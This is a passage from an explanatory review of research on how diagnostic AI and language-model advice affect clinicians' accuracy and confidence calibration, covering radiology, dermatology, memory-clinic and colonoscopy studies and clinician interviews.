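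The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph alone. Their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI and about 33% with it. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors. However, accuracy that is already so low without AI cannot fall much further. The better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

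Written explanations raised the physicians' accuracy least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the answer alone, though this difference was not statistically significant. They seemed to help calibration more, as the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the published version keeps this finding and describes it as physicians having a better sense of when to be cautious.

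That description may be too strong. The correlation, like the one Staal and colleagues used, appears to compare physicians with each other rather than each physician's right answers with their wrong ones. It also ignores the level of confidence, so it could be perfect even if every physician were overconfident by 40 points.

### Which explanations help radiologists

The form of an explanation can matter as much as whether one is given. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists had no AI help, while the others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

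Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. The ranked list gave no detectable benefit over no AI. The researchers also counted how often radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's first choice. Some of these figures are ranges because they depended on whether the model's explanation was correct.

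| What radiologists saw | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Seeing the model's reasoning mainly made radiologists more likely to accept correct advice. They agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw a single diagnosis without reasoning, so Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors holds only in comparison with the list. The model was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75% for the single diagnosis), and the benefit of seeing the reasoning disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all were wrong. The trial measured accuracy and agreement with the model rather than confidence.

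The poor result for the list is a reason for caution about tools that offer several possibilities to keep clinicians open-minded. The researchers suggest that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set, so radiologists stop thinking of others.

Heatmaps were more promising in a study of mammograms led by Filippo Pesapane. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists each read 200 examinations three times, first alone, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed incorrect ratings 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

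This is one of the few results in which an explanation reduced the harm from wrong advice, but the heatmaps may not account for all of the reduction. Every radiologist used them last, after reading the same mammograms twice. The planted errors may also have been easier to detect than real ones. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original analysis, they would sometimes have conflicted with the altered rating, whereas the heatmap for a real error would probably match the rating.

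Studies of dermatologists are also fairly positive. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) tested 76 dermatologists, whose balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% with explanations based on features that dermatologists use themselves. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. An earlier study of such a system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust in the system. Because the gain in accuracy in the later study was small, it is unclear whether the rise in confidence improved calibration.

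### Forming a diagnosis first

Several of the researchers above recommend that clinicians reach their own diagnosis before they see the tool's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results from the start, and the others had to record their own answers first.

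Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised their answers, and when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first seems to have made them both more independent of the AI and more attached to their own answer. It did not make them slower overall. Radiologists who saw the AI's output first became only slightly more accurate, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because they also followed its errors.

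Everett and colleagues compared the two orders among 70 physicians in the United States. Physicians scored 85% overall on written cases when the language model went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% with conventional resources alone. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the model went first. The model alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so on these cases physicians had more to gain from following its advice than from resisting it.

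Nearly all the physicians in both groups (96% and 97%) said that the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Yet among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's advice, did not change in 83, and fell in 12. Answering first evidently did not stop physicians from becoming more confident when their answers had not improved.

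In the dermatology study, seeing the AI first made no detectable difference to final accuracy for lay people or physicians. Xu and colleagues warn that it makes people more deferential, and found the largest increase (19 points) among physicians who saw written explanations. But they counted people as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both cases if the AI was wrong in two. Such a physician could easily be counted as deferential, so the measure partly reflects how hard the cases were.

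Pesapane's mammogram study also gives little support for the idea that deciding first protects radiologists from wrong advice. Radiologists followed 36.1% of the AI's wrong ratings when they saw the AI's rating first. When they read the mammogram first, they changed to the AI's wrong rating in 33.9% of cases.

Whether deciding first is worthwhile should depend on how accurate the tool is compared with the clinician. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with independent errors, only the tool was right in 287 disagreements and only the clinician in 117. Suppose deciding first makes the clinician 15 percentage points less likely to switch in both situations. The clinician would then miss 43 corrections and avoid 18 new errors. If the clinician were more accurate than the tool, the errors avoided would outnumber the corrections missed.

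Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a compromise suggested in the dermatology study, in which clinicians would state a hypothesis first and the AI would then point out other conditions to consider. The tool would widen the search rather than confirm an answer. The poor results with ranked lists suggest that researchers should test this approach before anyone assumes it works.

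### Checklists, feedback and selective advice

A checklist could slow clinicians down and remind them of things the AI can't take into account. McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, had 14 radiographers interpret five sets of bone and joint X-rays with AI, then again with both AI and a checklist. The checklist covered soft tissues, bones and joints, harmless variations and the AI's output.

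Neither accuracy nor confidence changed significantly. In the published scores, mean accuracy was 73% before the checklist and 67% after it, while mean confidence was 67% before and 68% after. No radiographer became more accurate. Three became less accurate and also less confident, so they had at least some sense of their difficulty. The researchers used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so they could not test the checklist's main benefit, protection against wrong advice. In this study, the checklist could only have no effect or lead radiographers away from a right answer.

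Feedback on past accuracy addresses calibration most directly. A doctor who learns that their "90%" diagnoses are right only 70% of the time can lower their confidence, or take disagreement from a tool more seriously. However, such feedback did not improve overall calibration in the experiment with residents described earlier. In *Are You Really Sure?*, calibration training seemed to help people choose between their own answer and an AI's, but the participants were not clinicians.

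Useful feedback also requires many cases with known outcomes. If a doctor is right 70% of the time at a given level of confidence, an estimate of that rate from 20 cases would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, compared with about 9 from 100 cases. A doctor could collect 100 cases for common conditions, but probably not for the rare ones where a tool might help most.

Selective advice shows a suggestion only when the tool is likely to be right, which takes part of the decision away from the clinician. Cohen and colleagues calculated how well a similar policy would have worked on their visual puzzles. The policy used the AI's answer when the AI gave one option a clearly higher probability than the others, and otherwise kept the participant's own answer. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the participants who saw the probabilities and decided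 for themselves.

The policy's results were calculated from existing answers, and nobody worked under it. The participants who gave those answers had seen the AI's advice on every puzzle, so a system that withheld some advice might do worse. The policy also imposed the AI's answer instead of suggesting it. A clinician given selective advice could reject it, or might trust it too much, knowing that the system shows only its best suggestions.

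Any such policy depends on a confidence score that separates right suggestions from wrong ones. The models that rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 for nearly every skin photograph would show almost all of their suggestions or almost none, depending on the threshold. Boie and colleagues also point out that a system that withholds more wrong answers will withhold more right ones. The withheld cases will tend to be the hard ones, where a clinician may need help most.

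### What a clinician can do when the tool agrees

Before taking reassurance from a language model's agreement, a clinician can check that the prompt didn't mention the suspected diagnosis. This takes almost no effort, and the evidence for it is fairly good, since the experiments described earlier suggest that language models tend to agree with a diagnosis included in the prompt.

If the tool worked from the clinician's own notes, it can't reveal what those notes omit. The most useful next step may be to look for a finding that doesn't fit the diagnosis, or to ask the patient something new. It also makes sense to keep any test that seemed necessary before the tool agreed, unless the tool has a good record on similar cases. This advice rests mainly on reasoning. Experiments show that clinicians become surer of a wrong diagnosis when the tool agrees with it, and that they seldom correct it.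 But trials of remedies have mostly tested whether clinicians follow wrong advice, not how to make them reconsider a diagnosis that the tool supports.

### What a clinician can do when the tool disagrees

Disagreement with the tool is a reason to return to the patient's data and look for evidence on both sides. The physicians who coped best in the study of lung disease did this, though the researchers didn't assign anyone to do so. If the tool gives an explanation, the clinician can check its claims, for example by looking at a border described as irregular or a blood test result described as raised. Fluent wording and a language model's stated confidence of 90% are not reasons to accept an explanation.

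If the evidence doesn't show whether the clinician or the system is right, the override rule is to follow whichever is more often right on similar cases, however confident the clinician feels. The rule is based on arithmetic and requires accuracy figures from similar patients, which a clinician may not have.

When a mistake would be serious, a further test or a colleague's opinion is safer than choosing between the clinician's answer and the system's. The veterinary radiologists who had already recorded an answer were less inclined to ask a colleague, so clinicians who answer before seeing the system's output might benefit from deciding in advance which disagreements will always lead to a second opinion.

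## Evidence from practice: records, surveys and interviews

Doctors who admit a patient to hospital write down a working diagnosis, and their wording gives some idea of how sure they are. *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* (Chen, Nagendran and colleagues, 2021) analysed 850 such records from the Royal London Hospital, all written by doctors below consultant level. The study did not involve a diagnostic tool. The admission form had no scale for confidence, so the researchers looked for words such as "likely" beside the diagnosis.

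### Certainty in hospital records

About half of the records (420) gave a single diagnosis, and 74% of these expressed no uncertainty. In 83 of the 420, the entry was only a symptom or a test result, such as chest pain or high potassium, which needs no qualifier. Even if none of these 83 expressed uncertainty, doctors named a specific condition without a qualifier in at least 226 of the other 337 (67%).

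A doctor who writes "pneumonia" may be certain, or may be hurriedly noting the most likely explanation. Records with several diagnoses were even harder to interpret. Doctors expressed some uncertainty in 80% of them, but a list can mean that the doctor is choosing between explanations or that the patient has several illnesses. Administrative rules may also affect the wording, since UK hospital coders can accept a "probable" diagnosis but not a "likely" one.

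Chen and colleagues could not link the working diagnoses to the diagnoses at discharge, so they could not tell whether unhedged diagnoses were right more often than hedged ones. The hospital records therefore show how doctors write about uncertainty, but not whether they were overconfident. Researchers can check hedging words when they know the outcome, as in the study of radiologists' use of "possibly" and "likely".

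### Using AI to confirm a decision

Interviews give a better idea of when clinicians use AI. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, mostly in Australia and New Zealand. Melanographers are skin imaging technicians, often with a background in nursing. Twenty-five of the clinicians had used AI tools, in research or with patients.

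Many of the experienced clinicians made their decision first and then looked at the AI's answer, even when they already felt confident. They described this as a way to check or validate their work. One melanographer said, "I quite like it when AI agrees with me," and a dermatologist said using AI had changed only their confidence. Clinicians used it for a second opinion in only a few cases, when they were still unsure. Even then, some would remove a suspicious lesion regardless of the AI's answer.

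Others treated the AI's warnings as a reason to examine a lesion again, which could correct an error they hadn't suspected. Newer melanographers tended to use the AI as a guide, and one said she had relied on it most when she started. Their experienced colleagues worried that this would stop them from developing their own judgement.

Trainee general practitioners in Germany describe similar habits with language models. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainees for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. Fourteen used it for ideas, such as diagnoses they had not considered, and nine used it to check a view they had already formed. One of the nine said they "really just want it confirmed" because they had no senior physician nearby to ask.

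Eleven of the trainees said AI reduced their uncertainty. Nine, including five of those eleven, said this reassurance could be false. One described "a false sense of security" when the AI suggested the same idea they had.

The order matters because a clinician who has already decided will often find that the tool agrees. In the earlier example with independent errors, a clinician who is right 65% of the time and a tool that is right 82% of the time agree in 596 of 1,000 cases, including 63 false confirmations. Suppose the clinician uses the tool only for validation. When it agrees, their confidence rises from 65% to 89%, as Bayes' rule allows. When it disagrees, they ignore it and their confidence stays at 65%. Their average confidence rises to about 80% while their accuracy stays at 65%, leaving them overconfident by about 15 points.

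All of that overconfidence comes from the disagreements, where the clinician is still 65% confident but is right only 29% of the time. A clinician can therefore respond correctly to every agreement and still be badly calibrated. The added confidence in the 63 false confirmations is a separate problem.

Experts have better grounds for using a tool as a checker. If the clinician were right 90% of the time, false confirmations would fall to 18 in 1,000 cases, and a diagnosis that clinician and tool agreed on would be right about 98% of the time. The clinician would also be right in about two-thirds of disagreements, so keeping their own answer would usually be sensible. Most of the dermatologists who described using AI as a checker were experienced, but some were trainees, and the interviews did not measure accuracy.

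### Checking answers against one's own knowledge

Most doctors who use language models say they check the answers. The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) describes a survey in which more than half of physicians used these models to support diagnosis and 97% said they vetted the output to some degree. The vetting could range from a quick glance to a search of the medical literature, and it is unclear from the figure whether physicians vetted answers they already agreed with.

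Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, asked 22 US physicians to work through three mock cases with ChatGPT-4, then interviewed them. The physicians said they used their own knowledge and experience to decide which parts of the chatbot's output were relevant. How much they trusted an answer depended on what they already knew.

These accounts may reflect first impressions more than settled habits. The physicians in Kerman's study had a median of three years' experience and were discussing mock cases. Only seven of the 22 physicians interviewed for *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* had previously used a chatbot for clinical purposes.

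Doctors can usually use their own knowledge to reject answers that look wrong to them, but they are likely to miss errors they share with the chatbot, because they already find those answers plausible. One of the German trainees recognized this difficulty, saying that they needed a certain amount of knowledge to notice that an answer was wrong. Westbrook's experiment with online searches suggested the same difficulty.

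Guidelines and reference works offer a more independent check, and 12 of the 17 trainees used them, but Dreher and colleagues describe this mainly as a way to deal with contradictions. If trainees open a guideline only when the AI contradicts them, they will not check it when they and the AI make the same error. The US health research agency AHRQ warns that clinicians may scrutinise an AI's output less when it supports what they already suspect. This warning is based on general research into how people use automated systems, not on measurements from clinics.

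### Confidence and a chest X-ray tool

At a clinic in Singapore, the more confident doctors tended to value AI more, although the reverse would be expected if they used it to make up for gaps in their own ability. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, interviewed 20 doctors at the clinic about a tool that sorted X-rays into normal and abnormal. Doctors could act on a "normal" result straight away, while "abnormal" X-rays went to a radiologist for a report the same day. Radiologists eventually reviewed every X-ray, and the clinic could recall a patient if the AI and the doctor had missed something.

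Doctors who were confident in reading X-rays found the tool more valuable, because they could use it to treat or discharge patients sooner. Less confident doctors preferred to wait for the radiologist. One worried that her own reading and the AI's output could be wrong and that she might face legal consequences.

Waiting was often sensible, since a radiologist's report usually took only an hour or two. These doctors acted on their doubts by turning to a source they trusted more than the tool. Similarly, six of the German trainees said they would discuss uncertain cases with colleagues. Low confidence may therefore lead clinicians to seek help from other people rather than from AI, especially when an expert is available.

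The Singapore doctors came to trust the tool when its results matched the radiologist's report or their own reading. A match with the radiologist is fairly good evidence that the tool is accurate, and stronger evidence than a match with the doctor's own reading, particularly if the doctor often misreads X-rays. Doctors may nevertheless find both equally convincing.

The clinic had set the tool to miss few abnormalities, which meant more false alarms. In an earlier local test, it detected 93.2% of abnormal X-rays but correctly cleared only 71.7% of normal ones. During ten weeks of the pilot, it labelled 410 of 587 X-rays abnormal. Some doctors felt it raised too many alarms, and when it did, they waited for the radiologist. The interviews can explain why doctors used or ignored the tool, but Kuang and colleagues did not measure whether its advice made the doctors' confidence more accurate.

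### Confidence measured with real patients

A few studies have recorded clinicians' confidence with and without a tool's advice as the clinicians assessed real patients, and compared their answers with later diagnoses or laboratory results. In a study of memory clinics, clinicians gave their confidence as a percentage. Colonoscopy studies have recorded whether confidence was high or low, which allows only a rougher test of calibration.

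In *Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression* (2019), Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues followed 429 patients at four European memory clinics who had memory or thinking problems but not dementia. Clinicians predicted each patient's future diagnosis and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They later repeated both steps using PredictND, a tool that combines test results and brain scans into a score for the likelihood of decline. After an average of 1.7 years, a clinician who did not know the predictions diagnosed each patient again.

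| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right about whether the patient would get worse | 328 (76%) | 330 (77%) |
| Mean confidence | about 65% | about 69% |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | about −11 points | about −8 points |

PredictND made the clinicians more confident but hardly more accurate. They changed 29 wrong predictions to right ones and 27 right predictions to wrong ones. If we take their confidence ratings as percentages, the clinicians were underconfident at first, so the extra confidence slightly improved their average calibration.

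The tool may not have caused that rise in confidence. The same clinicians returned to the same patients, typically about four weeks later, and the study had no group that reconsidered its predictions without PredictND. The accuracy was also unimpressive. Since 345 of the 429 patients (80%) did not get worse, predicting no decline for everyone would have been more accurate, although it would have missed every patient who declined.

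The clinicians may also have missed an opportunity to improve. Among 203 patients with very high or very low scores, PredictND alone was 6.4 points more accurate than the clinicians without it. With its help, the clinicians gained only about 3 points, which could have been due to chance. The study also examined prognosis rather than diagnosis.

Researchers can check a diagnosis much sooner when a doctor removes a growth and sends it to a laboratory. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence-Based Optical Diagnosis of Neoplastic Polyps during Colonoscopy* (2022) compared how doctors assessed small growths in the bowel by eye, with and without AI, during real examinations at several centres. According to a summary, *Real-Time AI-Based Diagnosis of Neoplastic Polyps*, doctors had high confidence in 74.2% of assessments without AI and 92.6% with it. Sensitivity, the share of growths needing removal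 that they recognised, rose only from 88.4% to 90.4%.

Confidence therefore rose much more than sensitivity. This could mean that the doctors became overconfident, or that they had been too hesitant before. To find out, we would need to know how often their high-confidence assessments were right with and without AI.

### Why calibration is hard to measure in practice

Hospitals seldom ask clinicians how confident they are. Chen and colleagues cite a review that found only nine studies of clinicians' certainty at the time of a decision. They suggest adding a 1-to-10 confidence rating beneath the working diagnosis on the admission form. Busy doctors might not complete it, and those who did might think harder because of it. That could benefit patients, but the ratings would no longer reflect ordinary practice.

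The AI's advice can be missing from the records too. The German trainees mostly used freely available programs on their own devices. A researcher later examining their patients' records might find the final diagnosis, but not what the AI had suggested or whether the trainee had already decided on a diagnosis before consulting it.

The correct diagnosis may emerge too late for a study to count it. In the PredictND study, a clinician changed the prediction for a 76-year-old woman from stable mild impairment to dementia after using the tool. She did not have dementia at her two-year visit, so the new prediction counted as wrong. A year later, after the project had ended, doctors diagnosed her with Alzheimer's dementia.

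Other patients' diagnoses may never be checked. One dermatologist in the melanoma interviews said that AI reassured them whenever they thought a lesion was benign. Clinicians usually leave such lesions in place, so no laboratory examines them, and a missed melanoma may come to light only if it grows or spreads. A study of only the lesions that clinicians removed would therefore leave out many of the cases where false reassurance matters most.

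A recorded final diagnosis may not be an independent check on the initial one. Doctors sometimes copy a colleague's diagnosis from one note to the next, so the discharge diagnosis can repeat an earlier error. A tool that suggests the same wrong diagnosis could make this more likely, because the doctor may then skip a test that would have revealed the error.

The same gaps limit what clinicians can report in interviews. They can accurately say that a tool makes them feel surer, but they can't report that it confirmed a wrong diagnosis if nobody has discovered the error, and they may remember the case as one where the tool helped. Partridge and colleagues also cite a 2020 survey in which dermatologists named better diagnostic confidence as one of the main potential benefits of AI. These answers reflect what dermatologists hoped for and don't show whether the extra confidence would be justified.

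The Singapore clinic avoids some of these obstacles because every X-ray gets both an AI result and a radiologist's report. If doctors also recorded their own reading and their confidence before and after seeing the AI's result, researchers could measure calibration against the radiologist's opinion within a day. But in the earlier local test, only about 9% of the tool's "normal" results were wrong. At that rate, about 15 of the 177 "normal" results in the ten-week period would be wrong. Only those the doctor had also read as normal would be false confirmations, so a single clinic might need years to collect enough of them.
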